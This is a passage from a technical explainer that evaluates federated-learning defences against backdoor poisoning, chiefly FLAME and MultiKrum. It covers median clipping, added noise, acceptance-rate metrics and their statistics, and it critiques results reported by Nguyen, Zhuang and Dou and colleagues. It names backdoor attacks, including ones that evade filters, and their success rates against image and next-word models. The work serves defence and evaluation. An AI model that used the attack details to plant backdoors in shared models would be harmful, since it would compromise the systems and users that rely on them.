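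### Clipping to the median

To continue the round, give the ten updates some lengths:

| Direction | Length | Filter's decision | Length after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8 | accept | 0.8 |
| 1° | 0.9 | accept | 0.9 |
| 2° | 1.0 | accept | 1.0 |
| 4° | 1.0 | accept | 1.0 |
| 5° | 1.1 | accept | 1.1 |
| 7° | 1.4 | accept | 1.15 |
| 10° | 1.2 | reject | – |
| 14° | 1.5 | reject | – |
| 30° (malicious) | 5.0 | reject | – |
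| 31° (malicious) | 5.0 | reject | – |

The fifth and sixth shortest of the ten updates have lengths 1.1 and 1.2, so the median length is S = 1.15. Only one accepted update is longer than S, and the server shrinks it to length 1.15 without changing its direction.

The bound is the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones, because the filter can fail. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and the filter accepts all four along with two honest ones. The attacker could then set the median of the six accepted lengths to any value. The median of all ten must still lie between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, because most of the clients are honest.

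The bound also has to change during training. Nguyen and colleagues found that honest updates get shorter in later rounds on all three of their main datasets, so a fixed bound that suits the start of training is too loose later. On network traffic from household devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 kept the BSR at 0% but also reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 let the BSR reach 100% once at least 35% of a malicious client's training data was poisoned. Using the median as the bound kept the BSR at 0% and accuracy high.

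Clipping can slow training because it also shortens honest updates, since about half of all updates are longer than the median. The slowdown seems to be small, at least on the data Nguyen and colleagues used. They trained models for six types of device with only honest clients, and FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training.

With clipping, one accepted malicious client can move the average by at most S/L, which is 1.15/6 ≈ 0.19 in the ten-client round. Clipping does not stop several malicious clients from pushing the average in the same direction.

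### Adding noise

Nguyen and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for images and text and λ = 0.01 for network traffic. With S = 1.15 and λ = 0.001, the server adds a random number with standard deviation σ = 0.00115 to each parameter. An operator should check that the code passes σ, not σ², to the random-number function. Here σ² is about 0.0000013, so passing it would almost eliminate the noise.

These numbers look tiny, but there is one for every parameter. In a model with d parameters the noise vector as a whole has a length of about λS√d:

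| Task | Parameters | λ | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 2.7 million | 0.001 | 1.6 S |
| Network traffic | 507,000 | 0.01 | 7.1 S |
| Reddit text | 20 million | 0.001 | 4.5 S |

In all three cases the noise vector is longer than any single clipped update. Training still works because the noise points in a random direction, and its standard deviation along any one direction is only λS. A larger λ suppresses backdoors more but also reduces ordinary accuracy more. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by varying λ on images and network traffic.

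### The 2022 evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on next-word prediction with Reddit posts, on intrusion detection with traffic from household devices such as cameras and power plugs, and on image classification, mainly with CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the headline results in percent, under the names by which the literature knows the attacks:

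| Attack | Data | BSR, no defence | BSR, FLAME | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100 | 0 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| Constrain-and-scale | Network traffic | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| DBA | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.2 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| Edge-Case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 79.3 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
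| Untargeted | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 46.7 | 91.3 |

The Reddit accuracies are low because predicting the next word is hard, and the model reached only 22.7% even with no attack. FLAME cut the BSR to 4% or less against every attack, but accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points under Edge-Case and by 3.7 under PGD. The paper states that accuracy fell by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but this is true only of the constrain-and-scale rows.

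FLAME also did better than the other defences that Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented. Under the constrain-and-scale attack, the coordinate-wise median also had a BSR of 0% on all three datasets, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.1%, compared with FLAME's 91.9%. Krum had a BSR of 100% on all three. The comparison did not include MultiKrum.

FLAME's performance depends on using all its stages together and on how each one adapts. Nguyen and colleagues combined an ordinary two-group clustering method with a fixed clipping bound and a fixed amount of noise, and measured a BSR of 51.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for FLAME in the same scenario. They also report that a research group that claimed to bypass FLAME had implemented only the clustering stage and later corrected its paper. Readers of a result "against FLAME" should check that the experiment ran all three stages.

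#### As the malicious share rises

Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60%. Below 50%, the filter accepted only honest models and the BSR was 0%. Above 50%, the defence failed because the filter looks for the majority group, which was now malicious. On image data, the malicious models differed enough from one another that the filter still rejected some, but it accepted most.

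When exactly 50% of clients were malicious, FLAME accepted every model because of its minimum group size. With 100 clients, a group needs at least 51 models to qualify. If the honest and malicious models form two tight groups of 50, neither is large enough after the first split, so the last qualifying group is the whole set. An operator therefore can't conclude that every client is honest when FLAME accepts every model.

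In another experiment, the server drew between 60 and 90 clients per round from a population of 100, of whom 25 were malicious, and the BSR stayed at 0% in every round. All 25 malicious clients would make up only 42% of a 60-client round, so this test could not violate the majority assumption. A server that samples ten clients per round could draw a malicious majority by chance.

#### When the filter fails

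The tests in which malicious models got through the filter are more informative. In one test on network traffic, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and used an attack designed to make their models hard to tell from honest ones. About two thirds of the models the filter accepted were malicious. The BSR was 100% with the filter alone and 0% with all three stages, and main-task accuracy with all three was 100%.

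Unequal data had the same effect, but milder. Nguyen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 by label groups, much as Cao and colleagues did, and varied the fraction of each client's images that came from its own group's class. With very uneven data, the filter no longer identified the malicious models, but the BSR under constrain-and-scale remained 0%. Accuracy dropped from 91.9% when the fraction was 0.6 to 91.0% when each client held a single class. These figures come from a round in which the model had nearly finished training, so they don't show how FLAME would affect a model that learned from such clients from the start, with almost half of them excluded every round.

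In both tests, the filter let malicious models through, but the backdoor still failed. Clipping and noise must have stopped it. Nguyen and colleagues credit mainly the noise, for which they give a theorem.

### How much the noise theorem proves

The theorem uses ideas from differential privacy, which limits how much a computation's output reveals about any one record in its input. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of outcomes on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. When ε and δ are small, the output hardly depends on any single record.

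Nguyen and colleagues apply this to a clean dataset and a poisoned one. If training gives nearly the same model on both, the poison has had no effect. Their theorem states that a model is free of backdoors if the server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = λS, where

λ = (1/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

The amount of noise that differential privacy requires depends on a model's sensitivity, the largest change in its parameters that a change in the training data can cause. The server cannot measure sensitivity without the clients' data. Nguyen and colleagues first show that adding independent noise to each local model is equivalent to adding a single noise term to the average. They then express the amount of that noise in terms of the local sensitivities Δᵢ, and replace the unknown quantity (1/n²) Σ Δᵢ² with S².

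They state this replacement as an approximation and do not derive it. If every sensitivity equaled S, the sum would be S²/n, so the approximation would call for more noise than necessary, which is the safe direction. But S is the median length of the updates that clients sent this round, while sensitivity is a worst case over all possible changes to the data, and they do not show that sensitivity is at most S.

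Nguyen and colleagues' second theorem is that backdoored models with unusual directions or large parameters have high sensitivity, so filtering and clipping reduce the amount of noise needed. They prove this only for linear models, whose output is the inner product of the parameters and the input. For deep networks, they rely on experiments and say that a formal proof is an unsolved problem even when all the data is in one place.

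The values of ε are a more serious problem. The evaluation used 3,705 for images, 395 for network traffic and 4,191 for text. Even at 395, the definition of differential privacy allows one probability to exceed the other by a factor of more than 10¹⁷¹, which rules out practically nothing. The textbook derivation of the formula for λ also assumes that ε is below 1. At these settings, the theorem's premise that the model is differentially private is no evidence of whether a backdoor is present.

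A calculation for a linear model, the case the proof covers, supports the same conclusion. For an input x, the noise changes the model's output by a random amount with standard deviation λS‖x‖. One malicious update, clipped to length S and averaged over L accepted models, can change the output by up to S‖x‖/L. With 51 accepted models, the malicious change can be about 20 times the size of the noise at λ = 0.001 and about twice its size at λ = 0.01. These ratios are for the worst case, which a guarantee has to cover, where the update is exactly aligned with the triggered input.

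The experiment offered in support of the second theorem used network traffic and 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. It applied fixed amounts of noise with and without the earlier stages (all results in percent):

| σ | Noise only: BSR / accuracy | With filter: BSR / accuracy | With filter and clipping: BSR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
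| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor, but only at a level that cut accuracy to 54.2%. With the filter in place, the smallest amount of noise tested was enough. But the experiment did not include a run with the filter and no noise, so the filter may have removed every malicious model by itself, making the noise unnecessary. Clipping improved accuracy here but made no visible difference to the BSR, which was already zero.

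The evidence for the last two stages therefore comes mainly from the test with 80 malicious clients out of 200, which did not measure the effects of clipping and noise separately. The test is good evidence that the full procedure can withstand some attacks that defeat the filter, but it can't be used to set λ for a new model. Nguyen and colleagues say that the privacy parameters depend on the median size of the clients' datasets and on the size of the model, but they give no formula, so the operator has to find λ by trial. The loss of accuracy is easy to measure with some test data. The effect on backdoors is harder to measure, because the operator doesn't know the attacker's trigger and can only measure the BSR for backdoors planted as a test.

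## How to measure acceptance rates

To measure an acceptance rate, the experimenter must know which updates are malicious. This is easy in a simulation, because the experimenter creates the malicious clients. On a live system, an operator can measure the rate only for malicious clients planted as a test.

For every update in every round, log the round, the client, whether the update is malicious, and whether the rule accepts it. Then count over all rounds together:

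MAR = malicious updates accepted / malicious updates received

BAR = honest updates accepted / honest updates received

With FLAME, an update counts as accepted if it belongs to the filter's main group, even if clipping then shortens it.

When the number of malicious updates varies between rounds, pooling all rounds can give a different MAR from averaging the per-round rates. Suppose the rule accepts the only malicious update in one round and rejects all four in the next. The pooled MAR is 1/5 = 20%, but the average of the two rounds' rates is 50%. A round with no malicious updates has no MAR, though its honest updates still count towards BAR.

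The label "malicious" should apply to the update, not the client, because a compromised client may behave honestly some of the time. In *FedIDM* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the attacker acts in only half of the rounds, picked at random. With one compromised client per round, 200 rounds contain about 100 malicious updates. Suppose MultiKrum rejects all of these but accepts 40% of the honest updates that compromised clients send in the other rounds. The MAR is 0%, but it would come out at about 20% if every update from a compromised client were labeled malicious.

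### Reading a rate against the number accepted

Let A be the average number of updates that the rule accepts per round. If every round has n updates and k of them are malicious, the rule accepts k·MAR malicious updates and (n − k)·BAR honest ones in an average round, so

k·MAR + (n − k)·BAR = A.

For MultiKrum, A is simply m. In the set-up that Zhuang and colleagues used, with n = 10, k = 1 and m = 4, this becomes

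BAR = (4 − MAR)/9.

BAR therefore cannot exceed 4/9 = 44.4%, even if MultiKrum never accepts a malicious update. If it always accepts the malicious update, BAR falls only to 3/9 = 33.3%. A BAR of 44% is thus the best value that m = 4 allows and does not mean that the rule is poor at recognising honest clients. BAR also adds no information here, because MAR determines it. All the MultiKrum results in Zhuang and colleagues' table of acceptance rates fit this formula to within 0.1 percentage points.

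A rule that picked four of the ten updates at random would accept each with probability 4/10, so both rates would be 40%. In general the chance level is A/n, and it changes a great deal with the number accepted:

| Updates accepted out of 10 | Chance level for MAR and BAR | BAR if MAR is 0% | BAR if MAR is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 10% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 40% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| 6 (FLAME's minimum) | 60% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
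| 8 | 80% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| 10 (FedAvg) | 100% | not possible | 100% |

The chance level also marks the point at which a selection rule stops reducing the attacker's influence. At m = 4, each accepted update has a weight of 1/4 in the average, compared with 1/10 under FedAvg, which accepts everything. With a MAR of 40%, the malicious client's expected weight is therefore 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/10, the same as with no defence. If MAR is higher than that, the rule makes the malicious client more influential. Nguyen and colleagues saw this happen when they compared defences. Some removed many honest models but too few malicious ones, and the attack then succeeded more often than with no defence.

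The number of updates FLAME accepts, A, varies, but a published MAR and BAR can be used to calculate it. Zhuang and colleagues' figures imply that FLAME accepted an average of 6.0 to 6.8 of the ten updates per round, close to the filter's minimum of six.

### Converting from other metrics

Many papers report detection metrics instead of acceptance rates. If "positive" means malicious, and a rejection counts as a detection, the conversions are:

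| Metric | In terms of MAR and BAR |
|---|---|
| False negative rate (FNR) | MAR |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | 1 − MAR |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 1 − BAR |
| True negative rate (TNR) | BAR |
| Detection accuracy | [k(1 − MAR) + (n − k)BAR]/n |
| Precision (malicious share of rejected updates) | k(1 − MAR)/(n − A) |
| Malicious share of accepted updates | k·MAR/A |

Detection accuracy is the share of all updates that the rule classifies correctly, and it can be badly misleading when few clients are malicious. Suppose there are n = 10 clients, k = 1 of them is malicious, and MultiKrum accepts m = 4 updates. If MultiKrum never accepts a malicious update, it classifies the malicious update and four honest ones correctly, for an accuracy of 50%. FedAvg accepts all ten updates, so it classifies the nine honest ones correctly and scores 90%.

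When there are no malicious clients, detection accuracy equals BAR. Dou and colleagues ran such a test with 100 honest clients on CIFAR-10. FLAME's accuracy was 0.57, so it rejected an average of 43 honest clients per round. They list the false positive rate as not applicable in their table, but by their definition it is 43%.

The conversions can also expose mistakes. Dou and colleagues define FPR as the share of honest clients classified as malicious, and FNR as the share of malicious clients classified as honest. In their tests with attacks, 30% of the clients were malicious. For the FLDetector defence, they report an FPR of 1.00, an FNR of 0.00 and a detection accuracy of 0.70 under a combined attack on one image dataset. With those error rates, FLDetector would have rejected every client, for an accuracy of 0.30. It would have had an accuracy of 0.70 if it had accepted every client.

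The two error rates are probably swapped, which would happen if the software treated "honest" as the positive class. FLAME's results also suggest this. The table gives 25 of them, for five attacks on five datasets, and all are consistent, allowing for rounding, if FPR and FNR are swapped. For the first attack on CIFAR-10, the printed FPR of 0.09 and FNR of 0.28 would give a MAR of 28% and a BAR of 91%. Swapping them gives a MAR of 9% and a BAR of 72%. This difference could easily change an operator's choice between FLAME and another defence.

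### What TPR and TNR mean in the FLAME evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues report a TPR and a TNR for FLAME's filter, but they divide by the number of models the filter rejected or accepted, whereas the usual rates divide by the true number of malicious or honest models. Their TPR is the share of rejected models that are malicious, which is normally called precision. Their TNR is the share of accepted models that are honest. The sentence that introduces TNR refers to the total number of benign models, which contradicts the formula beside it.

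One of their experiments had 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, and produced a TPR of 95.2% and a TNR of 100%. The two ways of reading these numbers give different outcomes:

| Reading | Malicious accepted | Honest accepted | MAR | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the filter's decisions (their formulas) | 0 of 40 | 58 of 60 | 0% | 96.7% |
| By the true class (usual definitions) | about 2 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 4.8% | 100% |

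The formulas Nguyen and colleagues use give a TPR of 40/42 = 95.2%, matching this result, if the filter rejected all 40 malicious models and two honest ones. Under the usual definition, the nearest possible values in a single round are 38/40 = 95.0% and 39/40 = 97.5%. An average over several rounds could come to 95.2%, but they report no variation.

The readings differ far more on the Reddit data, where FLAME had a TPR of 22.2% and a TNR of 100%. The filter accepted 78% of the malicious models by the usual definitions, but none by the formulas. Krum's result in the same table shows that the table uses the formulas. Krum accepts only one model, and its TNR was 0%, so that model must have been malicious. If 10 of 100 models were malicious, Krum's 99 rejections included the other nine, and 9/99 matches its reported TPR of 9.1%. The usual definition would have given 9/10, or 90%.

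With the same 10 malicious models, FLAME rejected all 10 and 35 of the 90 honest ones, for a MAR of 0% and a BAR of 61%. Its TPR is only 10/45, or 22.2%, because the filter rejects nearly half of all models and few models were malicious to begin with. The low TPR is therefore a poor measure of the filter's ability to catch malicious models.

At least one result in the paper does not follow the formulas. Nguyen and colleagues report a TPR of 0% and a TNR of 100% for a case where half of the clients were malicious and FLAME accepted every model. By the formulas, the TNR would be 50%, and the TPR would be 0/0 because the filter rejected nothing. The reported numbers are correct under the usual definitions. Readers therefore have to check each result against n and k before converting the rates. Where the formulas apply and the TNR is 100%, MAR is 0% and the filter rejected k/TPR models.

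### How precise a measured rate is

Zhuang and colleagues trained for 200 rounds with one malicious update in each, so one acceptance in a single run gives a MAR of 0.5%. Their table also includes a MAR of 0.17%, which a single run cannot produce. It matches one acceptance in 600 updates, so it presumably combines several runs.

If the rule accepts none of the malicious updates, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rule accepts each malicious update independently with probability p. The chance that it accepts none of N is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of the true rate at 95% confidence,

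p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N:

| Malicious updates tested, none accepted | Upper limit on the true MAR |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One acceptance in 200 rounds, instead of none, raises the limit from 1.5% to 2.35%. So 200 rounds per rule are not enough to show that a rule with a measured MAR of 0% is better than one with 0.5%.

For rates not close to 0% or 100%, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a MAR of 40% and N = 200, this is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±7 points. A measured MAR of 35% at m = 4 is therefore compatible with random selection.

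MultiKrum accepts exactly four updates in every round, so BAR = (4 − MAR)/9, and the error in BAR is one ninth of the error in MAR. At a MAR of 40%, the error in BAR is 0.4 points. Treating the 1,800 honest updates as independent trials would wrongly give 1.2 points.

#### Rounds from one run are not independent

All these calculations for MAR assume independent decisions, but the rounds of a training run affect one another. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced. The same clients return with the same data, and an accepted malicious update changes the model from which every later update starts. In an extreme case, decisions might come in blocks of ten rounds, with the same outcome throughout each block. A run of 200 rounds would then contain only 20 independent trials, and zero acceptances would be compatible with a true MAR of up to 14%.

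It is safer to treat each run as one observation with its own MAR, and to change the random seed between runs so that the division of the data, the sampling of clients and the starting model all vary. For example, if five runs of 200 rounds give 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 9%, their mean is 2%. Treating the 1,000 malicious updates as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%, which contains none of the five results. An interval based on the variation between the runs (using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom) is 2% plus or minus 4.9 points. Its lower end is below zero, which is impossible, so five runs this uneven are too few for this formula to be reliable either. Listing all five values is better in that case, because it at least shows that one run went badly.

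Zhuang and colleagues averaged BSR and accuracy over five runs, but in their main results they give standard deviations only for their own attacks. For the other attacks, a reader can't tell whether an average of 8% means 8% in every run or 40% in one run and 0% in the other four.

### What to report

A published acceptance rate should come with enough detail for someone else to calculate the chance level and repeat the test:

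- The values of n and k in each round, and whether k is fixed. If a server samples 10 of 100 clients at random and ten of the 100 are malicious, about a third of rounds will have no malicious client, and about 6% will have three or more, which is more than f = 2 allows for.
- For MultiKrum, f, m and the number of neighbours in each score. For FLAME, the minimum cluster size, `min_samples`, λ, and whether the filter compares whole models or updates.
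- The average number of updates accepted.
- How the experimenter divided the data among clients, including the formula and its parameter (such as q or α).
- The attack, and how much of a malicious client's data it poisons. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments this was half.
- The number of rounds and seeds, the total numbers of malicious and honest updates, and the rates for each run.
- A run with no malicious clients.
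- BSR and main-task accuracy, for the rule and for FedAvg under the same attack.

In the run without malicious clients, FLAME's BAR measures how many honest updates the filter discards. MultiKrum's BAR in this run is m/n regardless of the data, so it is uninformative. The useful measurements for MultiKrum are main-task accuracy and how acceptances are spread across the clients. With ten honest clients, an overall BAR of 40% could mean that each client is accepted 40% of the time, or that the same four are always accepted and the model learns nothing from the other six clients' data.

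BSR is necessary because a defense can accept malicious updates that do little damage. FLAME accepted 98.5% of malicious updates in one of Zhuang and colleagues' control experiments, yet the BSR was only 3.4%. Zhuang and colleagues count an attack as failed if its BSR is below 10%, which is the chance level for their ten-class datasets. The BSR of a model trained without any attacker would be a more exact baseline, since even that model may assign the attacker's label to some triggered images.

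A single BSR can also hide large swings during training. Zhuang and colleagues report that under an ordinary backdoor attack on FLAME with non-IID data, the BSR for one image model averaged 8% but peaked at 47%. The attack failed on average by the 10% criterion, but a model released at the peak would have had a working backdoor.

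## What the published acceptance rates show

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Zhuang and colleagues report MAR and BAR for MultiKrum and FLAME in one table, covering both IID and non-IID clients.

The set-up has 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. Each round samples ten clients, exactly one of them malicious, and training lasts 200 rounds. For the non-IID runs, the experimenters used the label-group split with q = 0.5. They trained three image classifiers. VGG19 and ResNet18, two large standard networks, learned CIFAR-10, and a small five-layer convolutional network (CNN) learned Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing in ten classes. In the ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger is a small square in the corner of the image. All rates are in percent:

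| Model | Client data | MultiKrum MAR | MultiKrum BAR | FLAME MAR | FLAME BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | IID | 0.5 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| VGG19 | non-IID | 10.1 | 43.3 | 16.6 | 73.5 |
| ResNet18 | IID | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| ResNet18 | non-IID | 3.0 | 44.1 | 5.6 | 74.9 |
| CNN | IID | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 66.8 |
| CNN | non-IID | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.3 | 66.8 |

With IID clients, both rules rejected almost every malicious update. Non-IID data raised the MAR on VGG19 from 0.5% to 10.1% for MultiKrum and from 0% to 16.6% for FLAME. The MAR rose less on ResNet18 and barely changed on the CNN. The CNN was tested on a different, easier dataset of clothing images, so its results don't show whether the small network or the dataset explains the difference. VGG19 and ResNet18 shared a dataset and a split, so the choice of network alone can change how much non-IID data raises the MAR.

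The rise for MultiKrum is less certain than FLAME's. Zhuang and colleagues also tested DBA, a backdoor attack that splits the trigger into four pieces. On VGG19 with non-IID clients, FLAME's MAR under DBA was 12.3%, close to its rate under the ordinary attack, but MultiKrum's was 0.5%, the same as with IID clients.

One of the FLAME entries is 0.08%, which matches one acceptance in 1,200 updates, or six runs of 200 rounds. If MultiKrum's 10.1% is also an average of six runs, it could come almost entirely from a single run with a high acceptance rate.

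### Errors to watch for in the source

The table's two-level header can come out scrambled when software extracts the text from the PDF, so anyone copying these rates should check the column order, which can be worked out from the numbers. MultiKrum accepts four updates per round, so its columns must satisfy MAR + 9·BAR = 400%. Only the first and third pairs of columns do, so the second and fourth belong to FLAME. For one attack, the paper's separate table of IID results for ResNet18 repeats a rate from the third pair and one from the fourth almost exactly (94.2% for MultiKrum and 99.0% for FLAME), so those two pairs are the IID results.

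A later table on FLAME with IID clients conflicts with the main table. For VGG19 under the ordinary attack, it lists a MAR of 16.58% and a BSR of 2.58%. The BSR agrees with the paper's other IID results, but the MAR is the main table's non-IID figure. The main table's IID figure is 0.0%. If 16.58% were the correct IID rate, FLAME's increase on VGG19 would disappear.

A copying error is more likely. The ResNet18 row of the same table has a MAR of 0.17%, which does match the main table's IID value, and FLAME's MAR also rises with non-IID data on ResNet18 and under DBA. The sentence discussing the later table also mistakenly swaps the two models' values, giving 16.58% for ResNet18 and 0.17% for VGG19.

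### Allowing for the number accepted

FLAME's BAR is about 30 points above MultiKrum's on the two large networks, mostly because FLAME accepts more updates, so the gap is not strong evidence that it is much better at recognising honest clients. By the counting identity, FLAME accepted an average of 6.8 updates per round on VGG19 with non-IID clients, and MultiKrum accepted four. If neither had accepted any malicious updates, their BARs would have been 75.4% and 44.4%. The measured values of 73.5% and 43.3% are both about 97.5% of those limits.

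FLAME's higher MAR has the same explanation, at least under the ordinary attack. FLAME's chance level was 68%, compared with 40% for MultiKrum. Dividing each measured MAR by its chance level puts the two rules on the same scale:

| Non-IID test | MultiKrum MAR ÷ chance level | FLAME MAR ÷ chance level |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ordinary backdoor | 25% | 24% |
| VGG19, DBA | 1% | 18% |
| ResNet18, ordinary backdoor | 8% | 8% |
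| ResNet18, DBA | 1% | 5% |

Under the ordinary backdoor, the two rules separated malicious from honest updates equally well. Under DBA, MultiKrum did better.

The malicious client also had nearly equal influence on the average under both rules. On VGG19 under the ordinary attack, its expected weight was 10.1%/4 = 2.5% with MultiKrum and about 16.6%/6.8 = 2.4% with FLAME, compared with 10% under FedAvg. The average BSR was 7.8% with either rule and 74.7% with FedAvg. Even a MAR of 17% can therefore accompany a large reduction in BSR, provided the malicious client's updates are accepted only occasionally and honest updates dilute them.

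### Accuracy can fall while BAR stays the same

The same runs produced these main-task accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Client data | FedAvg | MultiKrum | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | IID | 83.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| VGG19 | non-IID | 78.9 | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| ResNet18 | IID | 80.4 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| ResNet18 | non-IID | 77.6 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| CNN | IID | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| CNN | non-IID | 88.3 | 87.3 | 87.8 |

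On VGG19, MultiKrum's accuracy was 2.7 points below FedAvg's with IID clients and 20 points below with non-IID clients, but its BAR only fell from 44.4% to 43.3%. FLAME's BAR rose from 69.1% to 73.5%, even though its shortfall in accuracy grew from 4 points to 16.

Under DBA, MultiKrum accepted only 0.5% of the malicious updates when VGG19 was trained on non-IID data, but its accuracy was 64.8%, 14 points below FedAvg's 78.9%. FedAvg accepted every malicious update, so accepting them cannot explain MultiKrum's lower accuracy.

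MultiKrum also accepted about the same number of honest updates per round, 4.0 with IID clients and 3.9 with non-IID clients. But BAR does not measure which honest clients are accepted. This matters because when clients' data differ, MultiKrum can repeatedly reject updates trained on the same kinds of data.

That explanation doesn't account for the difference between the networks. ResNet18 trained on the same images with the same split, and its shortfall under MultiKrum was only 3 points. Zhuang and colleagues don't investigate why VGG19's shortfall is so much larger. For another attack on non-IID VGG19 under MultiKrum, the standard deviation over five runs was 3.3 points, so a gap of 20 points is too large to be chance. The ranking of MultiKrum and FLAME in that row is less certain.

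The result was milder in a smaller test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters naturally divided among thousands of writers. The ordinary backdoor had a BSR of 1.5% with FLAME and 2.0% with MultiKrum, and accuracy was just over 83% with both. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates or FedAvg's accuracy for this test, so the comparison above isn't possible here.

### Acceptance is not the same as harm

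The low rates so far are for attacks that are not designed to evade the filter. Under one attack that keeps malicious updates close to benign ones, MAR was 68% to 100% across all three models, both rules, and both kinds of client data.

All twelve of those rates are above chance, which is 40% for MultiKrum and 60% to 63% for FLAME in these runs, so the rules gave the malicious client more weight than FedAvg would have. On ResNet18, the average BSR was between 89% and 95% with either rule, the same range as with no defence. More skew in the client data did not help this attack. On VGG19, its MAR was 99.5% with MultiKrum and 100% with FLAME when client data was IID, but 91% and 93% when it was non-IID. The finding that non-IID data raises MAR therefore applies to the ordinary backdoor but not to every attack.

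A high MAR doesn't always produce a working backdoor, however. Zhuang and colleagues also ran three versions of a different attack on ResNet18 with IID clients (all results in percent):

| Version | FLAME MAR | BSR with FLAME | BSR with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Second | 78.3 | 28.2 | 83.4 |
| Third | 84.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

FLAME accepted more malicious updates from the third version than from the other two, but the third version did the least damage. FLAME did not cause this, because the BSR was 3.8% under both FLAME and FedAvg, which accepts every update. The third version's updates did not carry an effective backdoor. MultiKrum rejected all the malicious updates from all three versions and its BSR was still 3.1% to 3.2%, so 3.8% is close to the BSR of a model trained without malicious updates.

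The second version is harder to interpret. The BSR was 83.4% with FedAvg and 28.2% with FLAME. The FedAvg result shows that the updates could do harm, yet FLAME's filter accepted more than three quarters of them. Clipping, noise, and the occasional rejection may each have lowered the BSR, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

The same MAR can also occur with very different BSRs. In the control experiment where FLAME accepted 98.5% of malicious updates, the BSR was 3.4% on VGG19 but 46.5% on ResNet18. A high MAR with a low BSR may mean that later stages of the defence worked, or that the attack would have failed without a defence. To tell which, an operator needs the BSR under FedAvg as well as under the rule.

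These results also show that a rule's MAR depends on the attack. FLAME's MAR was 66% to 85% on the three versions above and MultiKrum's was zero, although the two rules rejected the ordinary backdoor on the same network almost equally well.

### Detection accuracy for FLAME

Dou and colleagues tested FLAME in 2025 as one of several baselines for their own detector. Their results seem to conflict with those of Zhuang and colleagues, because FLAME's detection accuracy did not fall as Dou and colleagues increased their measure of non-IID data.

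Without attackers, FLAME's BAR on CIFAR-10 was 57%, the lowest of the nine methods compared. Its BAR on the other four datasets was similar, between 56% and 65%. Every client took part in every round, and CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, so FLAME's usual minimum group there would be 51% of them. With ten clients per round, as in the 2024 study, the minimum is 60%. Part of the difference in BAR between the two studies therefore comes from the number of clients per round.

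Rejecting so many honest clients may have reduced the model's accuracy. With no attackers, the CIFAR-10 model reached 72% accuracy under FLAME, while Dou and colleagues report 85% for FedAvg. But FLAME's model did better under attack, reaching 77% to 79% in three of the single-attack tests. The attacks are very unlikely to have improved accuracy, and the filter accepted slightly fewer honest updates in those runs. Differences of five points or more may just be variation between runs, which the paper does not estimate.

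#### A higher score with more attackers

FLAME's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the share of malicious clients. "Trim" here is an untargeted attack and "scaling" is a backdoor attack:

| Attack | 0% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Scaling | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| DBA | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

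It looks as if the filter gets better as the attack gets larger, but simple counting produces the same pattern. Substituting the counting identity into the formula for detection accuracy gives

detection accuracy = (A + k − 2k·MAR)/n.

If FLAME keeps accepting 51 of 100 updates (A = 51) and MAR stays at zero, accuracy rises from 0.51 with no attackers to 0.91 with 40. This happens because FLAME always rejects close to half of the clients, and more of those it rejects are malicious as the number of attackers, k, rises.

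Even where scores rise, the formula can show that FLAME accepted malicious updates. With 40 malicious clients, a perfect filter that accepted at least 51 updates would score at least 0.91. FLAME scored 0.81 under the trim attack, so its MAR must have been at least about 12%. At the default share of 30% malicious clients, the paper's error rates give a MAR of 9% under this attack, after correction for the apparent swap. Across the other attacks on CIFAR-10, the corrected MAR was between 0% and 7%, except for 34% under an attack that adapts to the defence.

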